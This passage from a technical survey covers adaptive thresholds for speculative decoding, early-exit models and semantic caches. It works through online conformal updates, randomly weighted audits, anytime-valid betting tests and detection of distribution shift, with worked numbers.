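$$\tilde\gamma=\begin{cases}\gamma+\epsilon & \text{if } A\le a\\ \gamma-\epsilon & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \gamma\leftarrow\beta_2\gamma+(1-\beta_2)\tilde\gamma.$$

The threshold rises and shortens drafts when the full model accepts less than the target, and falls and lengthens them when it accepts more. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ smooth the changes.

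Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with fixed thresholds for a 13-billion-parameter model summarising news stories:

| Threshold | Draft tokens accepted | Speed compared with no drafting | Summary quality (ROUGE-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 74.9% | 1.38× | 0.107 |
| 0.4 | 85.2% | 1.52× | 0.107 |
| 0.6 | 90.9% | 1.58× | 0.107 |
| 0.8 | 93.5% | 1.55× | 0.107 |
| Adaptive | 91.9% | 1.57× | 0.108 |

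The worst threshold slowed the system but, unlike a bad threshold in ordinary early exit, did not make the text worse. The adaptive rule didn't beat the best fixed threshold, but it came within 0.01 of it without anyone having to try several values first. When Zhang and colleagues tracked the threshold over about 5,000 rounds, it varied a lot between models and datasets.

### AdaEDL's version of the rule

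Agrawal, Jeon and Lee (2024), in *AdaEDL*, changed both the stopping signal and the update. Their signal is the entropy $H$ of the drafter's probabilities, and drafting stops when

$$1-\sqrt{0.2\,H}<\lambda.$$

The left side approximates a lower bound on the chance that the full model will accept the token. It is 0.8 at an entropy of 0.2 and 0.4 at an entropy of 1.8. Their update raises $\lambda$ when acceptance is below the target, as before. When acceptance is high enough, it lowers $\lambda$ only if the full model accepted fewer tokens than the maximum draft length. If the full model accepted the maximum, a lower threshold could not have made the draft any longer.

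On news summaries with drafts of up to 16 tokens, AdaEDL produced 54.1 tokens per second. Stopping drafts based on the top token's probability, with the same update, produced 49.5, always drafting 16 tokens produced 36.3, and the model alone produced 25.7. On translation from German, AdaEDL produced 43.9 tokens per second, while always drafting 16 tokens produced 22.3, which was slower than the 29.8 produced without drafting.

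Agrawal and colleagues found that the speed still depended on the starting threshold, and suggested that many texts are too short for the rule to settle. Their settings support this. They took $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\beta_2=0.9$ from Zhang and colleagues, so each round moves the threshold by at most 0.001, and getting from 0.4 to 0.6 takes at least 200 rounds.

### Verification as feedback

The full model's checks can be used to do more than adjust a threshold. *When Drafts Evolve* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to keep training the drafter while the system runs, because they already show where the drafter went wrong and no extra computation is needed to find out. The paper's methods were up to 24% faster than the best earlier ones. The gain depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. With one drafter on school arithmetic, the system ran 1.03 times as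 fast as without updates at a very small learning rate, 1.28 times at a moderate one, and 1.22 times at a large one. Combining several drafters with different learning rates made it 1.41 times as fast.

One of their experiments also shows that the check has to be exact, because accepting paraphrases can change the answers. The experiment builds on a method that drafts whole reasoning steps and accepts those that mean the same as the full model's. On school arithmetic, the full model answered 94.3% of questions correctly, the original method 91.0%, and their improved version 92.9%.

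*Not-a-Bandit* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) chooses among seven drafters that specialise in different subjects. The bandit algorithms described earlier learn only about the option they have just tried, but this method can score every drafter on a single text checked by the full model, by comparing each drafter's predictions with that text. Scoring a drafter takes about 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 76 for a pass through the full model.

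Liu and colleagues compared online scoring with a classifier that assigned each query to a drafter in advance. The classifier chose the right drafter for every test query until they added an instruction to read the question carefully and generate two answers. It then sent 98% of medical questions and 90% of mathematics questions to the wrong drafter. On the medical questions, Qwen3-8B produced 28 tokens per second with the classifier and 66 with online scoring. The shift slowed generation, but the full model still determined the answers.

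Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *AgSpec*, work on coding agents, which often repeat text from files and earlier attempts. The drafter finds a passage that matches the latest output and copies what follows. The length of the copy is the length of the match times a scale $s$, up to a cap. After each check,

$$s\leftarrow s+\eta\,(\tau-\mathbf 1[\text{the full model rejected part of the draft}]),$$

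where the last term is 1 after a rejection and 0 otherwise. Like AdaEDL, AgSpec skips the update when the full model accepts a draft that has reached the cap.

In the long run, this rule pushes the share of drafts with a rejection towards $\tau$. Lee and colleagues choose $\tau$ based on the overhead of checking. In their worked example, a draft token is worth checking if it has at least a 10% chance of acceptance. This makes $\tau$ 0.9, so nine drafts in ten should contain a rejection. That target is acceptable in speculative decoding, where a rejection only means some checking, but it would be absurd for early exit, where each disagreement is an answer already served.

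The time needed to check drafted tokens depends on how busy the hardware is. With one request at a time, drafts of up to 32 tokens were 14% faster than drafts of up to 8, but with 16 requests at a time they were 30% slower. At 16 requests, adding the online scale to the 32-token limit cut the share of rejected tokens from 78% to 50% and raised throughput by 66%. In one call without the scale, the drafter proposed about 26 tokens a step, and the full model accepted fewer than two. With the scale, the drafter proposed about four until the agent began copying code, then returned to full-length drafts.

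### The same update for early exit

The same kind of rule can control the disagreement rate of a system like Apparate. Return to the usual direction, in which a query exits when its confidence, a number from 0 to 1, is at least $\lambda$. Let $d_t$ be 1 if the answer served to query $t$ differs from the final output and 0 if it matches, let $\alpha$ be the target rate, and let $\eta$ be the step size. After each query, the system sets

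$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(d_t-\alpha).$$

With a target disagreement rate of 5% and a step of 0.05, each disagreement raises the threshold by 0.0475 and each match lowers it by 0.0025. One disagreement therefore cancels nineteen matches, so the threshold has no net change when exactly 5% of cases are disagreements.

To see what this guarantees, add up the changes over $T$ queries. The intermediate thresholds cancel, leaving

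$$\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1=\eta\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}d_t-\alpha T\right).$$

The sum in brackets is the number of disagreements above target, so it can be large only if the threshold has risen a long way. But the threshold has a ceiling. Above 1, no confidence is high enough to exit, the full model answers, and $d_t$ must be 0, so the next move is downwards. The threshold can rise only from a value of 1 or less, and by at most $\eta(1-\alpha)$, so it never exceeds $1+\eta$. Dividing by $\eta T$ gives

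$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}d_t-\alpha\ \le\ \frac{1+\eta-\lambda_1}{\eta T}.$$

If the threshold starts at 0.5, the step is 0.05 and there are 10,000 queries, the right side is $0.55/500=0.0011$. With a 5% target, the average disagreement rate can't exceed 5.11%.

The bound holds even if the queries shift suddenly, drift, or come from someone trying to defeat the system. Unlike the methods in earlier sections, this update needs no assumption about the traffic, because it uses the result of every query.

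The update needs every result. If it ran on an ordinary early-exit log, where the recorded disagreement is always zero, it would lower the threshold after every query until all queries stopped at the first exit.

### Adaptive conformal inference

The argument comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They study prediction sets, which should contain the correct answer in all but a share $\alpha$ of cases. Their method adjusts the error rate it asks for, $\alpha_t$, by

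$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the answer and $\gamma$ is the step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which makes the next set larger, much as a disagreement raises an exit threshold. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) shows that this is a special case of updating the threshold directly. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (2022) extends the proof from misses to any bounded loss, so an operator could also control, say, the share of pixels that differ from the final output.

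For prediction sets, the bound works in both directions:

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

When $\alpha_t$ is below 0, the set includes every possible answer and can't miss, and when it is above 1, the set is empty and must miss. Early exit has no setting that must miss, because all the answers may match the final output even if every query leaves at the first exit. The threshold then keeps falling. After 10,000 easy queries with a step of 0.05, it could fall from 0.5 to −24.5. If the traffic then became harder, the system would have to serve 516 answers that disagreed with the final output before the threshold rose above 0 again.

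The operator can prevent this by never letting the threshold fall below 0. The bound still holds because this correction only makes the system more cautious. Capping the threshold at 1, however, breaks the bound. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the full model answers a query, so the threshold falls to 0.9975. The system then exits early on the next query, with a confidence of 0.998 and a wrong answer. The threshold should rise to 1.045, which would prevent early exits for the next 18 queries. If the software resets it to 1 instead, the same thing can happen again two queries later, and half of all answers could disagree with the full model's.

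Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the daily volatility of stock prices, where the correct value arrives the next day. Their target was 90% coverage, measured over two-year periods. With a fixed $\alpha_t$, coverage at times strayed far from 90%, for example for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. They plotted four stocks on which the fixed method clearly failed, but say the adaptive method did well on all twelve they examined.

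This is better than the theorem guarantees. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 and a starting value of 0.1, so over 500 trading days the bound allows the miss rate to be up to 36 percentage points off target.

### A good average and a bad hour

The bound limits the number of disagreements above target but not their timing. The next table compares two step sizes for a target of 5%. The last row assumes that an easy period has lowered the threshold to 0 and that every later query has a wrong early answer with full confidence.

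| | Step of 0.05 | Step of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise after a disagreement | 0.0475 | 0.00475 |
| Highest possible average over 10,000 queries, starting at 0.5 | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| Disagreements in a row before exits stop | 22 | 211 |

Suppose a service with the smaller step handles 10,000 queries in a day. The first 2,000 are easy, and the threshold falls to 0. The traffic then changes for an hour, during which 500 queries arrive. The first 211 answers all disagree with the final output, and 225 disagree by the end of the hour, a rate of 45%. If the rest of the day adds 275 disagreements, the daily average is exactly 5%, and the system appears to be on target on a dashboard that shows only this average.

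A larger step shortens the bad period but makes the threshold less stable. For a rule as sensitive to its threshold as DEER, a single rise of 0.0475 would overshoot the whole useful range. The threshold keeps jumping even when the traffic is stable, because each result moves it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* therefore considers steps that shrink over time, which let the threshold settle but make the system slower to react to a late shift.

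Some instability is unavoidable if the long-run average has to be very close to the target. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) starts from ideal predictions, whose chance of error is always exactly $\alpha$. Over $T$ cases, their number of errors still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)T}$. For an error rate of 5% and 10,000 queries, that is about 22 errors. The update with a step of 0.05 never allows more than 11 disagreements above target. It therefore has to become more cautious than the traffic requires after an unlucky run, and it relaxes too far after a lucky one.

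For prediction sets, Gui and colleagues prove that this cost appears once the permitted gap between the average and the target shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt T$. With a looser limit, a single method can satisfy it on any sequence and still do about as well as ordinary calibration on stable data. Their method uses the ordinary calibrated threshold and overrides it only when the running count of errors is about to break the limit.

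This still limits only the running total. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) addresses short periods with a method that adapts to the size of the shift and a bound on how far the method's setting can be from the correct one. Unlike the long-run guarantee, this bound requires the distribution of scores to be reasonably smooth.

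## Checking the final output on a sample of queries

The update in the last section relies on having the final output for every query. When early exit is used to save computation, the system has the final output only for queries that never reached the threshold. An operator can audit an early exit by running the query to the end, but this uses the computation that the exit saved, so the operator can audit only some of the exits.

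### What completed queries leave out

Suppose a network has one early exit with a threshold of 0.80, and these ten queries arrive after a shift:

| Query | Confidence | What happens | Early answer same as final output? | Visible to the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | exits | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.95 | exits | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.93 | exits | **no** | no |
| 4 | 0.91 | exits | yes | no |
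| 5 | 0.88 | exits | yes | no |
| 6 | 0.85 | exits | **no** | no |
| 7 | 0.74 | runs to the end | yes | yes |
| 8 | 0.71 | runs to the end | yes | yes |
| 9 | 0.66 | runs to the end | yes | yes |
| 10 | 0.52 | runs to the end | no | yes |

The operator wonders whether a threshold of 0.70 would be safe. Queries 7 and 8 would then exit too, and both of their early answers match the final output. The log contains no disagreements among the six exits either, so the estimated disagreement rate is 0% at both thresholds, while the true rate is 20% at both. The operator should raise the threshold above 0.93, but the log contains no evidence of this.

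Completed queries can show whether a looser threshold would add disagreements, but not whether the exits already taken were wrong. Answers with more confidence than those to queries 7 and 8 may still be less reliable if the shift makes the model overconfident.

Dong and colleagues make the same argument about reasoning models. When a stopping rule halts a model before it reaches the correct answer, the answer that would have revealed the mistake is never produced, and the wrong answer looks like any other.

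Employers have the reverse of this problem, since they see the work only of candidates who cleared the hiring bar. Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied how many trials it takes to find a good threshold when results are visible on only one side, in *Learning Thresholds with Latent Values and Censored Feedback* (2023). If small changes in the threshold can't raise the reward abruptly, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ trials, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. Without such a condition, no finite number of trials may be enough. In their example, one threshold between 1/2 and 9/16 earns 11/16, no other earns more than 9/16, and the results at other thresholds aren't enough to locate it.

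### Weighting random audits

The remedy is to choose audits at random. The system selects each arriving query with probability $q$, the audit probability. If a selected query exits early, the system also runs the rest of the computation. A selected query that runs to the end anyway needs no extra computation.

Let $a_t$ be 1 if the system selects query $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $d_t$ be 1 for a disagreement, as before. The estimated disagreement rate over $T$ queries is

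$$\hat D=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{a_t}{q}\,d_t.$$

The audits find each disagreement with probability $q$, and each one found counts as $1/q$ disagreements, so on average every disagreement counts once. With $q=1/3$ in the ten-query example, the audits find neither, one or both of the disagreements at queries 3 and 6. The estimated number of disagreements is then 0, 3 or 6, with probabilities 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. These estimates average to the correct number, 2, but each individual estimate is wrong.

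The selection has to be random. An operator who audits only the least confident exits will miss the confident mistakes. The audit probability may differ between queries, as long as the system weights each result by the probability it used and always keeps that probability above zero.

If the true disagreement rate is $D$ and queries are independent, the standard deviation of the estimate is $\sqrt{(D/q-D^2)/T}$. For a true rate of 5% and 10,000 queries, it is 0.2 percentage points if the system audits every query, 0.7 points at $q=10\%$ and 2.2 points at $q=1\%$. An estimate of 5% at $q=1\%$ is compatible with true rates from about 1% to 9%.

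Audits take less computation than one might expect given this noise. If early exit saves 40% of the computation and an audit continues from where the model stopped, auditing 10% of queries reduces the saving to 36%.

### The online update with audits

The weighted disagreement can replace $d_t$ in the full-feedback update:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\left(\frac{a_t}{q}\,d_t-\alpha\right).$$

With a target of 5%, a step of 0.05 and $q=10\%$, an audited disagreement raises the threshold by 0.4975, about half its useful range. Every other query lowers it by only 0.0025, so one unlucky audit could switch off early exit for a long time.

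A step of 0.005 brings the rise back to about 0.05, but then the threshold reacts slowly. If it has fallen to 0 and every confident answer is suddenly wrong, it takes about 210 queries on average to rise above 1, compared with 22 under full feedback and a step of 0.05. The smaller audit probability makes the update about ten times slower for jumps of about the same size.

The long-run argument from the last section still works, because the threshold can't rise once it is above 1. It now limits the weighted count, whose expected value equals the expected number of real disagreements. So

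$$\mathbb E\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}d_t\right]\le\alpha+\frac{1+\eta/q-\lambda_1}{\eta T}.$$

With a starting value of 0.5, a step of 0.005 and $q=10\%$, the expected disagreement rate over 10,000 queries is at most 6.1%, compared with 6.0% under full feedback. This expected rate is an average over the random choice of audits, but in a single run the actual rate can easily be 0.7 percentage points above or below the weighted rate.

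### A semantic cache with random audits

The most direct test of this idea comes from semantic caches, which store a language model's answers and reuse one when a new query is similar enough to an old one. Reusing an answer corresponds to an early exit, and calling the model corresponds to the full computation. As with early exits, the system can check a stored answer only when it calls the model.

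*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) presents Surplus, a cache that limits wrong answers to a chosen share of all queries. Surplus scores each query for the risk that the stored answer is wrong, sorts the scores into 48 bins, and reuses stored answers only for queries in the safest bins. It updates the number of bins it reuses answers for every 100 queries.

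Surplus sends 20% of the queries in open bins to the model as audits. The user gets the model's answer in these cases, so an audited mistake does no harm. To estimate how many wrong answers it has served, Surplus counts each audited mistake as four, or $(1-q)/q$, where $q$ is the audit rate. Cui and colleagues prove that the expected difference between this estimate and the true number is zero at every point, whatever order the queries arrive in. Surplus also makes a second estimate from the bins' error rates, and uses the larger of the two to decide whether it has served more wrong answers than allowed.

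They tested error-rate limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on five streams, which included chat prompts, web searches and classification tasks. Two of the streams drifted. Surplus stayed within the limit in every run, and its highest error rate was 0.84 times the limit. One alternative called the model for the first 10% of the stream, used those queries to set a threshold, and then kept it fixed. On a stream sorted by class, with a limit of 1%, its error rate ended between 11.4% and 12.5%. Across the three limits, its highest error rate was 18 times the limit.

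It is harder to tell how much of this success comes from the audits. Cui and colleagues tested Surplus without the running check on spent errors and, separately, without the labels that the bins get from queries sent to the model. On the drifting streams, Surplus stayed within its limits when only one was removed, but reached 1.23 times the limit when both were. Completed queries helped because they showed when a closed bin had become safe to open. Removing the running check raised the share of reused answers by only 0.4 points on the shuffled streams and 1.5 on the drifting ones.

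### When every label costs a prediction

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a harsher setting. For each input, the system can either make a prediction or request the correct label, but not both, so it never receives the correct label for an input it made a prediction on. Each prediction is a set of possible labels, and a threshold controls the set's size.

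The OCPQ algorithm keeps a running score for each of several thresholds. For each input, it requests a label with probability $\varepsilon$. A label shows how every threshold would have done on that input, so OCPQ updates all the scores, weighting the result by $1/\varepsilon$. When it doesn't request a label, it picks a threshold at random, with higher-scoring thresholds more likely to be picked.

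For a stream of $T$ inputs, they set $\varepsilon=T^{-1/3}$, which is 5% for 8,000 inputs and 1% for a million. The total reward lost compared with the best fixed threshold then grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, which they show is the best possible rate in this setting. They also prove that choosing cleverly when to ask can't improve this rate in the worst case, though it may help when the stream has a pattern to exploit.

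Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on a safety monitor that sorts prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. They trained the monitor on ordinary prompts. Its accuracy was 78.5% on prompts of that kind and 59.1% on adversarial rewrites of harmful requests. OCPQ used labels for about 5% of the prompts. At the same coverage, its prediction sets were larger than those of Gibbs and Candès's adaptive method, which used every label, but Skalse and colleagues call the gap surprisingly small.

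The guarantee is much weaker than the results. With 32 thresholds and the 6,404 rewritten prompts, the formula allows coverage to fall 25 percentage points below the chosen setting, so a setting of 90% guarantees only about 65% coverage on average. Counting every request for a label as a failure causes part of the shortfall. That would be too harsh for early exit, where an audited user still gets an answer.

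Some systems get feedback on their predictions only when they succeed. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, give the example of document search, where users can point out the right document only if it is among the results. Their guarantee assumes that the data don't shift. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) addresses the same kind of feedback when the data do shift. An early-exit system gets less feedback than either paper assumes, because a served answer doesn't show whether it matches the final output.

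### How many audits are enough

To show with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 5%, an operator needs 59 random audits without a disagreement, the same number that Dong and colleagues needed for recalibration. With 200 audits, the operator can allow up to four disagreements. The larger sample is much less likely to reject a threshold that is in fact safe:

| Audits | Disagreements allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | 2% | 5% |
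|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% | 4.8% |
| 200 | 4 | 95% | 63% | 2.6% |

The audited queries are sampled from all traffic, so if 60% of queries exit early, 59 audits require only about 35 extra full runs, because the rest run in full anyway. An operator who uses the same sample to test two kinds of stopping rule and deploy the one that uses less compute must split the 5% chance of error between them, which raises the minimum sample from 59 queries to 72.

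### Looking at the results more than once

These sample sizes assume that the operator chooses the number of audits in advance and tests once, but a monitor tests repeatedly. If an operator runs a test every day with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Similarly, an unsafe threshold that fails today might pass by luck next week.

Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, avoid this with a test based on betting. The operator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets, at each query, that the disagreement rate is below 5%. With a bet of size $b$, the money is multiplied by

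$$1+b\left(0.05-\frac{a_t}{q}\,d_t\right).$$

If the true rate is 5% or more, these bets don't make money on average. Ville's inequality then caps the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units at 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check after every query and declare the threshold safe as soon as the money reaches 20.

Suppose the system audits everything. With the largest allowed bet, 59 matches in a row are enough, as in the ordinary test, but a single disagreement loses all the money. With a bet of 0.5, each match increases the money by 2.5% and each disagreement reduces it by 47.5%. The operator then needs 122 audits if there are no disagreements, or 149 if there is one. An ordinary test with one disagreement needs 93, so being able to look at the results at any time requires 56 more audits in this case.

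A small audit probability forces smaller bets, because a weighted disagreement could otherwise push the money below zero. At $q=10\%$, the largest bet is about 0.1, and the money takes 598 queries without an audited disagreement to reach 20, with about 60 of them audited. Xu and colleagues also let the audit probability depend on the query and use predicted errors to reduce the noise. In simulations and on real data, their method needed fewer labels than simpler ways of choosing what to label. Their proof assumes that queries keep coming from the same distribution, so it can support a threshold on current traffic but doesn't guarantee that the threshold will stay safe if the distribution changes.

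### How long a shift goes unnoticed

To detect a shift, the operator can bet the other way, that the disagreement rate is above 5%. A bet tuned to a rate of 20% multiplies the money by 4 after each audited disagreement and by 0.84 after each match. For a rate of 10%, the best multipliers are 2 and 0.95. The operator raises an alarm when the money reaches 20 units.

The next table gives the approximate average delay and the number of disagreements among early answers during that delay, assuming 1,000 queries an hour and a test that starts when the shift does.

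| Disagreement rate after the shift | Audits until the alarm | Auditing 1% of queries | Auditing 10% of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 2.5 hours, 500 disagreements | 15 minutes, 50 disagreements |
| 10% | 160 | 16 hours, 1,600 disagreements | 1.6 hours, 160 disagreements |

More traffic shortens the delay in hours, but the number of disagreements before the alarm stays the same. Only a higher audit probability or a more sensitive test reduces that number.

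A test reacts more slowly after a long quiet period, because the matches have used up nearly all the money. The operator can avoid this by restarting the test every day. If the true rate is a steady 2%, the version tuned to 20% then gives a false alarm on at most 0.3% of days, or about once a year.

Tests that average over the whole time since deployment have a similar weakness. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) designed a test that allows continuous monitoring and controls false alarms for any form of shift, provided that some correct labels arrive. An operator could use final outputs from audits as those labels. Their test looks for a rise in the running average of the error, as does *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). If the disagreement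 rate is 2% for 10,000 queries and then jumps to 20%, the running average doesn't reach 5% until 2,000 queries later. By then the system has served about 400 more disagreements, and the test can't raise an alarm until there is enough evidence that the average is above the limit.

### Detecting harm between audits

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) tried to monitor a model without new labels. They trained a second model to predict the first model's error from the input. They then used old labelled data to choose a cutoff on the predicted error that separated inputs with large errors from the rest. The monitor tracks the share of new inputs whose predicted error exceeds the cutoff, and raises an alarm when that share has clearly risen.

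They tested it on four tabular datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals. They left some groups out of the training data and gradually brought them back, which produced thousands of shifts. The monitor detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A version that averaged the predicted errors instead of counting large ones detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The error predictions were poor in both versions, explaining at most about a quarter of the variation, but the counting version only had to separate large errors from small ones, which helped.

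In a test on US census data, a model trained on one state was used on other states and years. The monitor detected only 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. On average, the alarm came 427 observations after the shift, which is quick for a method that needs no labels.

The protection against false alarms depends on the share of inputs that exceed the cutoff but have small errors not rising after deployment, which unlabelled data can't confirm. The monitor also can't detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

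For early exit, an operator could train such a model on past audits to predict disagreement with the final output. Concept shift would not matter, since it doesn't affect disagreement, but unfamiliar inputs would still be a problem. It would therefore be safer for an alarm from this monitor to raise the audit probability than to reset the threshold. The weighted estimate stays correct if each audit's weight uses the probability that applied at the time.

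### Audits with and without labels

An audit without labels measures disagreement, which can be far from measuring correctness, as semantic caches show. *MVR-cache* (Noshad, Zheng and Wu, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the system calls the model and records whether the stored answer matches the new one. *Many Steps into One* (2026) compared the reused answers from a cache of this kind with the correct answers. The cache's limit covered only disagreement with the model, and between 62% and 92% of the reused answers were wrong, roughly in line with the model's own error rate on those questions.

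Dong and colleagues recommend auditing the stopping rule on a sample of current traffic with known correct answers. The operator runs both the stopping rule and full reasoning on the sample, then counts the lost questions, which only full reasoning gets right. The full run is needed to distinguish these from questions the model would have got wrong anyway. The operator should recalibrate if the lost-correct rate exceeds the target or if they know that the traffic has changed.

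An operator can estimate the lost-correct rate by labeling only the audits where the early-exit answer differs from the final output, because early exit can't lose a correct answer when the two agree. Suppose they differ in 12 of 200 audits, which is too many to show that disagreement is below 5%. People label those 12 and find that early exit lost a correct answer in four, gained one in three, and replaced one wrong answer with another in five. Four losses in 200 audits are few enough to show that the lost-correct rate is below 5%, so the operator can leave the threshold where it is.

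To estimate how often the final output is right, the operator also needs to label a random sample of the 188 audits that agree and combine the results with those from the 12. The estimate also depends on the quality of the labels. In the tests of Surplus, human reviewers held reused answers to web searches to a stricter standard than the one used for the benchmark's labels, so a cache that met its limit by those labels could still exceed it by the reviewers' standard.
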